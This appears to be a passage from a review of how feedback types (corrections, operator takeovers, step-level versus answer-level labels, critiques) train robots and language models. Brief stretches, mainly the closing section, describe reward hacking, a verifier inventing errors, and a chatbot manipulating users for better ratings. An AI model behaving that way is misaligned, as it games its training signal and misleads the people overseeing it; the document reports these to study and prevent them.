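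It isn't surprising that descriptions did well, because each one gives the true reward for a particular kind of moment and leaves almost no credit assignment, while a rating covers up to 50 steps with one number. A person would find descriptions much harder to give. She would have to put a value on the average of about 50 similar moments, which might be a posture no robot ever took, and do it 10,000 times. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people is difficult.

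For the running, hopping and swimming robots, rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations had a poor step-by-step correlation with the true reward but could still train good policies. A humanoid robot came close to expert performance with a reward learned from demonstrations, while the ant robot did poorly with rewards that correlated well. Potential shaping could explain why a poorly correlated reward can train a good policy, since it can change the reward of every step without changing which policy is best. A reward model may also have learned to recognise the experts' habits, and a policy that copies those habits will do well wherever the experts did.

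Such a reward model may not help in situations the experts never encountered. Metz and colleagues say that their learned rewards are well defined only for behaviour like that in the recordings, and they tested each policy in the environment it had trained in. The experiment therefore shows which feedback produced good behaviour in a familiar setting, but gives little evidence about which would convey the trainer's intent in a new one.

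The "corrections" were also unusual in that each was a whole segment by an expert, and the reward model learned only that it was better than the original. A trainer who changes one turn and leaves the rest alone also shows where the problem was. In early trials with feedback on single steps, corrections did worst, and mixtures of feedback did better without them. This is weak evidence against corrections in general, because the reward models in those trials were simpler and the researchers tried only one robot.

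### What simulated trainers leave out

When Metz and colleagues introduced RLHF-Blender, they wrote that the quality of human feedback might vary with the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training, and the trainer's personality, knowledge and effort. A simulated trainer has none of this variation unless a researcher adds it.

Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback in some runs. Descriptions held up best, while rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their accuracy. But the researchers had to decide how many errors to add to each kind of feedback, and real people may be much less reliable at one kind than another. The errors were also random, whereas a person may make the same mistake every time.

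Human corrections are less reliable than the simulated ones, which always improved on the original. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and took control when they thought it necessary, usually when progress had stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so copying every correction would often not have improved on the robot's own action.

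*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) compared teaching a robot through rewards with teaching it through demonstrations of the right actions, both given by real people. Demonstrations led to smaller errors over short runs, up to 279 time steps in one setting and 69 in the other. Over longer runs, the robot behaved more stably when it had learned from rewards given by people trained to give them. This fits the theory that robots that copy actions drift over time.

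### How long a segment to judge

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips, and also single frames, of simulated robots and games. Longer clips helped the learner more per comparison but less per frame. Getting the same results from single frames would have taken many more comparisons. Shortening clips below a second or two saved people little time.

The choice formula explains why longer clips can help. If one robot scores 0.1 points more than another at every step and the trainer's β is 1, she picks the better robot 52% of the time after seeing one step and 99% of the time after seeing 50. But a comparison carries at most one bit of information, however long the clips are. Once a trainer can judge short clips reliably, longer ones only spread that bit over more frames.

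An error-free trainer doesn't need the extra context that longer segments provide. In early trials by Metz and colleagues, a policy trained on comparisons of single steps did as well as one trained on the true reward, once the researchers averaged the predictions of several reward models. A program can compare single steps perfectly, but a person who sees one frame of a running robot may not know whether it is about to fall. In their main experiment, Metz and colleagues kept the maximum segment length at 50 steps, so the ranking of the six kinds of feedback might differ for shorter or longer segments.

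### From a push to a changed goal

A person standing beside a robot arm can correct it by pushing. Most arms give way and then return to their planned path, as if someone had bumped into them by accident. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the push as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose an arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, and a person presses it down. The robot then updates its estimate of her goal as follows:

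1. The robot starts with a planned path, the best one under its current estimate. The estimate consists of weights, one for each *feature* of a path, such as how close it stays to the table.
2. The arm gives way to the push, and the robot measures the force.
3. The robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. It treats the bent path as the one she would have preferred.
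4. It adds up each feature along both paths and adjusts the weights:

   new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path)

   The number α sets how quickly the robot learns.
5. It plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task.

The robot could also skip the weights and just follow the bent path. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the person didn't want coffee carried over a laptop. The robot that adjusted its weights avoided the laptop after four corrections, while the one that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person. Weights also apply beyond where the person pushed, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to the next one too.

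But a push usually changes more than one feature. Suppose the person pressing the arm down also pulls it a little towards herself. The total for closeness to the table rises by 5, and the total for closeness to her body rises by 2. If α is 0.1, the weights rise by 0.5 and 0.2, and the robot starts to plan paths nearer to her body, which she never wanted. To avoid this, Losey and colleagues adjust only the weight of the feature that changed most. A simulated person who made this kind of mistake had to correct the robot 3.56 times on average with this method and 5.24 times without it.

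They also tested the method with people and a real robot arm. Ten people used less force and spent less time correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that only yielded to them. The participants also felt the learning robot understood them better (5.1 versus 1.7 on a 7-point scale), but didn't find it more predictable.

Twelve other people then tried the robot with and without the one-feature rule. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, the rule brought the robot closer to the right goal. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately.

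The researchers had chosen the goal themselves and shown people the right path, so they could check what the robot had learned. They also calculated the path it would plan with its final weights if nobody pushed it. The one-feature rule led to a better path when both features had been wrong, but not when only one had. The rule assumes that people correct one thing at a time and that each push is independent of the others. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops the second assumption and interprets several pushes together.

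Mehta and Losey (2022) combined demonstrations, corrections and preferences by training a single reward model on all of them. Metz and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each of their six kinds of feedback and averaged the predictions. The average matched the best single kind for one running robot, but for a walking robot it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Adding kinds of feedback didn't reliably help in their setup, although in theory each extra kind can rule out more possible goals.

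### Taking over the controls

An operator can also take control of a robot when it goes wrong. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined such takeovers with an outcome score in a system called HIL-SERL. The robot usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then practises while an operator watches and takes over when necessary. A program uses the camera images to give a reward only when the task is complete. The robot learns from its own actions and the operator's, but can choose different actions if those succeed more often or sooner.

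For most tasks, the researchers also trained a robot that only imitated the demonstrations and corrections, using HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the operator decides when to step in. It practised for as many attempts and received a similar number of takeovers. These are four of the tasks, each with 100 test attempts:

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success, imitation only | Success, HIL-SERL |
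|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. A robot that only imitates cannot discover that a quicker movement would work, whereas HIL-SERL gets its reward sooner if it finishes sooner.

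The outcome score wasn't always enough without corrections. Luo and colleagues trained robots on three tasks with about ten times as many demonstrations but no takeovers. They succeeded 48% of the time at inserting the memory card, never at assembling the dashboard, and always at flipping an object in a pan. Robots trained without demonstrations or takeovers failed at all three. On the first two tasks, corrections probably helped by producing enough successes to learn from.

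### Testing the robot without its operator

A robot's success during takeover training can be misleading, just as a person's performance during practice can. *HiFun* (2026), which describes a system for training robots in skilled manipulation, points out that every successful correction completes the task. A robot can therefore appear to succeed nearly every time while its operator does the difficult part. To check for this, researchers track the *intervention rate*, the share of steps under human control.

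In the HIL-SERL experiments, the intervention rate eventually fell to 0% and the success rate reached 100%, while the robots trained by imitation still needed frequent help. Both kinds of robot had received corrections, so how much help they needed at the end depended at least partly on how they learned from those corrections.

A stricter test evaluates the finished policy with no operator involved. This resembles a retention test, but without the day's wait, because a stored policy doesn't change over time. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, ran this test with 60 attempts per task. (The two papers have different first authors named Luo.) Their method learns from successful human attempts how promising each situation is. It also keeps the robot's actions close to human ones without requiring it to copy any of them.

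| Task | Imitation only | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing a two-branched cable | 5% | 0% | 95% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, depending on the task. HIL-SERL did worse than imitation on every task here, although it had beaten imitation on every task in its inventors' comparison. It also did badly in the HiFun experiments, where its intervention rate stayed high for the full hour of training while HiFun's fell towards zero on all six tasks.

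An hour is less than most of HIL-SERL's original training runs took, which may explain part of the difference. The robots and tasks also differed, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. However, another group, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), got HIL-SERL to 100% success on six tasks of their own in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. These conflicting results make it hard to say how well takeovers work in general, and a single success rate depends as much on the learning method and the laboratory as on the feedback.

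Most of these tests also repeat the task from training. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), however, tests each simulated driving policy without an expert in an environment not used in training. This measures how well the policy transfers to a new environment as well as how well it drives without help.

### Does help make robots dependent?

Robots can become dependent on help for reasons that the guidance hypothesis doesn't cover. Suppose the delivery robot keeps getting stuck behind a pillar, and each time the trainer steers it to the door. The robot's records show that driving behind the pillar led to a successful delivery, so it may start going there more often. This is a credit assignment mistake, because the robot's bad move gets credit for the trainer's rescue. Luo and colleagues advise operators to avoid repeated long takeovers that end in success, because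 these make the robot overestimate its chances of success, especially early in training.

Imitating the operator can also hold a robot back once it is able to do better. The ReF-HIL researchers tested this on the cable-routing task by training a second version of their robot with a constant penalty for departing from human-like actions. Both versions needed less and less help at first. After about 70 minutes, the original version succeeded 90% of the time with no help, while the penalized version succeeded 45% of the time and was still under human control for 11.3% of steps. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of this gap could be luck. The penalty also prolonged the robot's imitation rather than the operator's help, so this isn't a direct test of the guidance hypothesis.

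HIL-SERL is evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, since its robots got a lot of help early on and ended up needing none. Its operators stepped in less as the robot improved, as in bandwidth feedback, so the falling intervention rate is partly a result of learning and can't show that withdrawing help caused any of that learning. The size of the fall can also mislead, because a system that needs more help at the start has more room to improve. In *ARMADA* (2025), the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 for an earlier system, Sirius, but ARMADA had started out needing more help.

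Some researchers now plan in advance how the operator will reduce interventions. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator complete the task in the first three to five attempts. After that, the operator should let the robot explore when it first goes badly wrong, and step in early only if this keeps happening. After five failures in a row, the operator gives another full demonstration. The researchers advise this because they observed that the timing of interventions affected how well robots learned, but they admit that operators can't follow the advice strictly.

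A program can follow such a rule exactly. Liu and colleagues replaced the operator with software that steers the robot back towards a single recorded demonstration. The software switches off permanently once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions. After 8 to 35 minutes of training, the robot succeeded without help in 50 out of 50 attempts on each of five tasks. A robot trained for as long with 20 demonstrations but no interventions succeeded in between 0 and 20 attempts per task. This comparison shows that a robot trained with automatic corrections can work alone, but not that switching them off was necessary. The starting positions didn't vary, so the robot needed to learn only one version of each task.

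In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a robot arm with elastic ropes to hold up a small humanoid while it practised walking on a treadmill. They gradually lowered the arm by 2 centimetres over 50,000 training steps, until it carried almost none of the humanoid's weight. When the humanoid practised swinging, the arm sometimes helped the movement, sometimes opposed it and sometimes kept still. This resembles the stylus experiment in which a robotic arm pushed people off course, except that the arm here also helped the learner.

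A direct test of dependence would give two learners the same early help and then withdraw it from only one. *RISE-RL* (2026) made this comparison with language models, which received guidance based on a scoring rubric while they learned to write and to answer health questions. After the researchers removed the guidance, benchmark scores kept rising. When they left it in place, scores levelled off or fell late in training, and the writing score ended 2.8 points below its peak. The timing of the withdrawal seemed to matter less, since models that lost the guidance at step 40 or step 100 still did better on average than models that never had it.

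## Experiments on language models: judging steps or judging answers

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a maths problem. With outcome supervision, a trainer judges only the answer, which a program can easily check against an answer key. With process supervision, she judges every step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of faulty reasoning that led to a correct answer. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? One model correctly answered 12, but wrote in its reasoning that he "goes out 6 face masks every day."

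A trainer who only wants right answers has no reason to object to this solution, but one who wants a maths tutor does, and can't convey that objection to the model by marking only the answer.

### How a step-level reward model works

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. The researchers labelled every step before that point correct and every step from there on incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels for 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution. The labels contain less information than that number suggests. With a six-step solution, an annotator has seven options (one for each step and one for "no mistake"), so the judgment carries at most 2.8 bits, compared with at most one bit for marking the answer right or wrong.

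A second language model, called a *process reward model*, then learns from these labels. It reads a problem and a solution up to some step, and estimates the probability that everything so far is correct. An *outcome reward model* reads the same text, but its labels record only whether the finished solution reached the right answer.

Developers use reward models in two ways. In selection, the policy writes many solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one, while the policy stays the same. In training, the policy learns using the reward model's scores as its reward. Training requires a more reliable reward model, because the policy keeps shifting towards whatever scores well, including solutions that score well by mistake.

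### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Some versions saw five worked examples and then learned only from whether their own answers were right. Others first imitated human-written solutions, which the researchers count as a form of process supervision. Each version wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose the final one. Annotators then looked for reasoning mistakes in solutions that had the right answer.

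| How the policy learned | What chose the solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
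| Written solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Written solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models that learned from answers alone got nearly as many problems right as models that learned from written solutions, and they needed only a few tokens (words or parts of words) of human-supplied text per problem instead of hundreds. But the reasoning behind their right answers was flawed far more often.

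The paper's headline result, a fall in flawed reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%, does not measure the effect of step labels. The 14.0% comes from earlier work with a different and much larger model. The 3.4% comes from a policy that started from written solutions and then trained on an *outcome* reward model, which was itself trained without human judgments of steps. The fairer comparison is within the study, between 12.4% for answer checks and 3.5% to 3.8% for the versions with human step labels.

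Those percentages are also rough. Annotators examined 200 solutions per model and often disagreed about whether a step was wrong, even though they had the same instructions. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a flaw counts only when both annotators saw it, and rises to 22.8% if one annotator is enough.

The outcome reward model did well because it had partly learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% with the answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad steps can help, as when a chatbot gets better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

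### 800,000 step labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of supervision on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels of single solution steps. Their process reward model, choosing among many solutions to each problem, picked one with the right answer for 78% of a representative set of test problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model. The model also learned more from the labels when the researchers chose which solutions to label instead of picking them at random.

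According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. One likely reason is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that a weak reward model overrates.

OpenAI also argued that process supervision is safer, because it rewards a model for reasoning in a way that people endorse. Safety measures often reduce performance, and researchers call this loss an *alignment tax*. Here the safer method also performed better, so OpenAI described the tax as negative, "at least in the math domain." But the experiment tested only the selection of solutions. The policy that wrote them never trained on the step judgments, so the result can't show how such training would affect its reasoning or accuracy.

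Since then, developers have switched to getting most step labels from programs and other models instead of people. They have also found that they can train strong reasoning models by checking only the models' final answers.

### Whose judgment a step label contains

Labels for steps can come from at least four sources, and the same word, "correct," means something different in each:

| Source of the label | A step counts as good if |
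|---|---|
| A person | She judges it to be right |
| Repeated attempts to finish from that step | The policy often reaches the right answer |
| Another language model | That model judges it to be right |
| A reference solution | Its result matches a value in that solution |

Only the first row directly records a trainer's judgment. The second row is the automatic method described earlier in the theory of step rewards. *PRO-Step* (2026) names Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM (both 2024) as the methods that used it to produce step labels at large scale.

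These labels depend on the model's abilities as well as on the step. If a model takes a sound but unfamiliar first step and then reaches the right answer in one of four attempts, the step scores 0.25. If it instead makes a slip that it usually notices later, and reaches the right answer in three of four attempts, the slip scores 0.75. A human trainer would rank the sound step higher. The scores accurately predict success, but they contain no information about the trainer's intent beyond the answer key.

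When another model provides the labels, the learner receives the trainer's intent indirectly. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a strong reasoning model label only the solutions that their process reward model was most uncertain about. Their reward model matched or outperformed one trained on twice as many labels.

Inferred labels are still useful for selection in maths. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a process reward model trained on them consistently beat an outcome reward model at picking among 64 solutions to MATH problems. The training data had no step labels for science questions or programming. There, the smaller process reward model did better than its outcome counterpart in programming and worse in science, while the larger one did better in science and worse in programming. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based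 Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which existing process reward models typically failed to generalise to harder maths and did worse than ordinary language models told to criticise a solution step by step.

### Tying step scores to the answer

One weakness of many process reward models is that they score each step separately, so it isn't obvious how to combine the scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a *conditional reward model* to predict h(t), the probability that a solution goes wrong at step t given that it was still on track before. The probability that it is on track after T steps is then

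S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and each step receives the reward log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of S(T). If a four-step solution has risks of 2%, 5%, 40% and 2%, then S is about 0.55. The third step gets a reward of −0.51, and the others get between −0.05 and −0.02. This is potential shaping again, with log S as the credit.

The researchers trained several reward models on the same Math-Shepherd labels and had them pick among solutions to 500 MATH problems. These are the shares of problems for which the chosen solution was right, for reward models based on a small Qwen model:

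| What chose the solution | From 8 solutions | From 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| Outcome reward model | 51.6% | 49.2% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Conditional reward model | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| A perfect judge | 73.8% | 90.2% |

As in OpenAI's experiment, the process reward models' lead over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions. For 90% of the problems, at least one of the 128 solutions was correct, but the best reward model picked a correct one for only 57%.

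The researchers also tried *beam search*, where step scores should matter most because the reward model repeatedly selects the most promising partial solutions for the policy to continue. The conditional reward model led in most cases, but ordinary process reward models barely differed from outcome reward models. With 100 candidates on the MATH problems, the ordinary process reward models were slightly behind for two of three policies and about three points ahead for the third.

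The conditional reward model learns about answers, even though it evaluates steps. Zhang and colleagues say a solution has gone wrong once it can no longer reach the right answer, and they treat every solution that ends in the right answer as never having gone wrong. The face-mask solution would therefore count as correct throughout.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and a program checks the answers. Each solution's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a solution gets the same credit. If 2 of 8 solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Because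 credit depends on how the rest of the group did, a pass/fail mark works much like a comparison with the model's other attempts.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

1. It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models may label steps badly, and people can't label enough of them.
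3. Policies learn to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the work.

DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that process reward models are good at selecting answers and guiding a search. In large-scale training, however, they found the benefit small compared with the extra computation. They give no figures for this, and add that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. The three reasons concern the difficulty of getting a reliable judgment of a step, and none implies that such a judgment would be uninformative.

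R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since the answer reward did not depend on readability. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. Accuracy fell slightly, but the researchers kept the reward because people prefer to read one language. This reward gives feedback on the process without judging individual steps.

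### Small models and conflicting results

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a large advantage for step rewards. They trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on the GSM8K word problems. The step reward was the share of a solution's steps whose results matched the calculations in a written reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were too long.

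| Reward | Right answers | Sound reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answers | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

The paper's figures contradict its abstract's claim that training on steps alone led to more valid reasoning than training on answers alone. The model trained only on steps got the most answers right, but its reasoning was the least sound and its solutions differed most in length from the reference solutions. Palandye and colleagues note that the model sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. A reward for each matching calculation gives no credit for how the calculations fit together.

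The researchers trained each version only once, so part of the ten-point gap in right answers could be luck. The step reward also drew on a whole written solution, while the answer reward drew on one number, so the step reward plausibly taught the model more about how to solve such problems. But a sound solution that took a different route could lose credit under the step reward.

A much larger comparison had the opposite result. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) did 1,668 training runs on six small models, with most of the main comparisons planned in advance. They derived step rewards from outcomes by cutting each solution at five points, having the policy finish it several times from each cut, and crediting each segment with the change in the success rate. These credits are advantages, which the theory recommends over raw success rates.

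After the same number of updates, the model with step rewards was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained on answers alone. But with four continuations per cut, 91% of the text that the policy generated went into estimating the step rewards. For the same number of tokens, answer-only training made 584 updates and step-reward training made 50. With equal resources, the ranking reversed:

| Continuations per cut | Deficit at equal tokens | Deficit at equal training time |
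|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 11.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 6.8 points | 2.2 points |

*(How far step rewards fell behind answer-only training, in percentage points of accuracy.)*

In a further study, four variants of step rewards ran for as long as answer-only training took to use up its tokens, and finished 1.1 to 5.2 points behind it. To save compute, Singh and colleagues also tried predicting success from the policy's internal state instead of generating continuations. This method scored within two points of answer-only training at equal tokens and slightly below it at equal training time.

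This is good evidence that step labels inferred from outcomes aren't worth the extra computation for short maths problems and small models. It is only weak evidence about longer tasks, where a single mark has to cover many more decisions. VinePPO, an earlier method of the same kind, beat answer-only GRPO, but it used more continuations and models already trained on the task, so the details of the method matter too. No one judged steps by hand in either comparison.

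The same researchers found that choosing the problems was an easier way to get more out of answer checks. In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all right or all wrong. With eight solutions, that happens less than 1% of the time if the policy succeeds half the time, but about 43% of the time if it succeeds 90% of the time. Training on problems with a predicted success rate near one half improved two of the six models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points at equal tokens. The museum visitors who drew circles for a cartoon bear also learned faster with a success rate near one half. But the informativeness of such problems alone doesn't fully explain the gains. Both models that improved would otherwise have failed more than half the time, yet a third model that would have done the same showed no significant gain. For the two that improved, the gain disappeared when the researchers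 steered them towards harder problems. Doubling the initial learning rate helped almost as much as choosing problems.

### Using both kinds of label

Step labels and answer labels can be combined. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept a fixed set of step labels and added answer labels, up to nine for each step label. Accuracy rose from about 69% to above 72% when the reward model guided a beam search, and from about 63.2% to 65.8% when it served as the training reward. A developer who can get only a few step judgments can therefore supplement them with answer checks.

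Models trained only on answer labels can even learn to judge steps, as Uesato and colleagues had noticed. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that became better at finding faulty steps while they trained only to judge whether whole solutions were right. But one of them, a Qwen model, got worse at finding faulty steps later in training while its judgment of whole solutions improved quickly, so a developer who measured only its judgment of whole solutions would have missed the decline.

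Zhang and colleagues used their conditional reward model for training as well. It worked about as well as checking answers directly, without needing an answer key during training. With some other learned rewards, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces a similar failure to adding up step rewards, and uses answer checks as part of the remedy. (How learners exploit their feedback is the subject of the next section.)

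### Marking spans and tokens

A maths solution divides naturally into steps, but an essay or a long factual answer doesn't. In 2023, Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the exact passages of an answer that contained errors and label the kind of error. They trained one reward model to judge irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages within sentences, a second to judge the facts in each sentence, and a third to judge whether the whole answer left anything out. Policies trained on these rewards made fewer errors than policies trained on comparisons of whole answers. Developers could also reweight the three rewards to get, for example, fuller or shorter answers.

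Wu and colleagues changed both the unit and the content of the feedback, so their result doesn't show that a finer unit is better by itself. Their choice of units still makes sense, because a false statement appears in a particular sentence but a missing fact has no location in the text.

In *on-policy distillation*, the unit is a single token. The learner writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, then works out how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. A common form of the reward is

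log(teacher's probability) − log(learner's probability)

If the learner gave a word a probability of 0.5, the reward is −2.3 if the teacher would have given it 0.05, and +0.18 if the teacher would have given it 0.6. As in DAgger, the feedback covers situations the learner's own choices lead to, so the learner also finds out what the teacher would do after a mistake.

Alibaba's 2025 "Qwen3 Technical Report" states that on-policy distillation brought an 8-billion-parameter model to about 74% on AIME problems. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached about 68% and took roughly ten times as much computing time.

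That comparison leaves out the work of making the teacher. Somebody first had to train a stronger model to do what they wanted, using some other kind of feedback. Token-level marks pass on everything about the teacher's behaviour, whether or not the developer intended it, much as the learners who followed an expert's table tennis stroke could have picked up the expert's personal habits. So on-policy distillation is an efficient way to copy an intent already trained into a model, but it doesn't help a person convey a new one.

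### Written critiques of whole proofs

A mathematical proof has no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then accept them as valid. To fix this, they judged the reasoning as a whole rather than step by step.

Mathematicians first gave each whole proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. A *verifier* model then learned to write a critique of a proof and end with a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

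This reward counted only the score, so a verifier could invent errors in a bad proof and still get full marks. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded some of the critiques, and another model learned from their grades to check whether the errors in a critique were real and justified its score. When this check was added to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its critiques, as judged by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores were no more accurate than before, so a developer who looked only at them would have seen no difference between a verifier that found real errors and one that made some of them up.

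The model that writes proofs trains on the verifier's scores. It also has to assess its own proof, and its total reward, provided that it keeps to the required format, is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its critique)

If a proof is fatally flawed, the model receives a reward of 0.24 for saying so and explaining why, but nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. A sound proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1, so the model gains much more by fixing errors first than by only admitting them.

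The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The paper doesn't compare it with the same model trained without the verifier, so it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed. It does show that feedback on a model's reasoning can work when given on whole proofs.

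Mathematicians also had to judge only some of the proofs. In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and its checks labelled all the new proofs without human help. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

In training, the proof writer's reward is still a single number. A written critique is more useful when the model is solving a problem, because the model can read it and revise its proof. On shortlisted Olympiad problems, proofs kept improving over up to seven rounds of revision. *STRIDE* (2026) trains a verifier to turn the final result into a short written analysis of each step. This analysis gives the learner much more information than a pass/fail mark, but because it is derived from the result, it may differ from what a teacher would have written.

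### When there is no answer key

For writing, advice and conversation, developers have neither an answer key nor an accepted standard of proof. DeepSeek used comparisons to train R1 on such tasks. Its earlier model V3 compared pairs of responses, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. A reward model trained on these pairs then scored R1's responses for helpfulness. Because V3 made the comparisons, they conveyed DeepSeek's intent only to the extent that V3's judgments matched it.

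DeepSeek used this reward for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because R1 might have learned to exploit it with longer use. It used the more reliable answer checks for maths and programming throughout.

For helpfulness, the reward model scored only R1's final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. For safety, a second reward model scored the entire response, including the reasoning, because harmful material could appear anywhere in it.

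Judging steps is possible in some of these tasks, but the steps need different tests. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024), a model scores each line of a medical note that another model has written from a consultation. In one note, a line with an invented treatment for neck strain scored 0.0067 out of 1. The same note left out a planned MRI scan. This error wasn't in any single line, so the system needed a separate score for whether the section was complete. *PRO-Step* deals with models that look up documents as they reason, where each step must follow logically and be supported by what the model found.

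When an agent acts on a computer over many steps, even an expert may not know whether one action was right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers therefore estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome. These estimates have the same weakness as other inferred labels, and the outcome itself may be a poor guide to what the trainer wanted.

Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb is to judge outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to judge the process otherwise. But judging the process requires a trainer who understands it. Engineers can measure how much power a chip design uses without knowing why a program put each part where it did. To judge each placement, they would need to know a lot about chip layout. If a model is better at layout than they are, they may reject a good placement because it is unfamiliar.

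## Experiments on learners that exploit their feedback

DeepSeek gave up on step rewards partly because its policies learned to exploit the model that scored the steps. This is *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns a high reward through behaviour that the trainer would reject if she understood it. Feedback that works for one learner can fail for another that searches harder for reward, because the second is more likely to find behaviour the trainer never thought to penalise. Researchers have observed reward hacking with praise, step scores, pass/fail marks and comparisons.

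### Praise that rewards going in circles

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained programs with rewards and punishments, and found that all but one had given more reward than punishment in total. A learner that adds up such rewards may do best by looping forever, as with the virtual dogs described earlier. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem.

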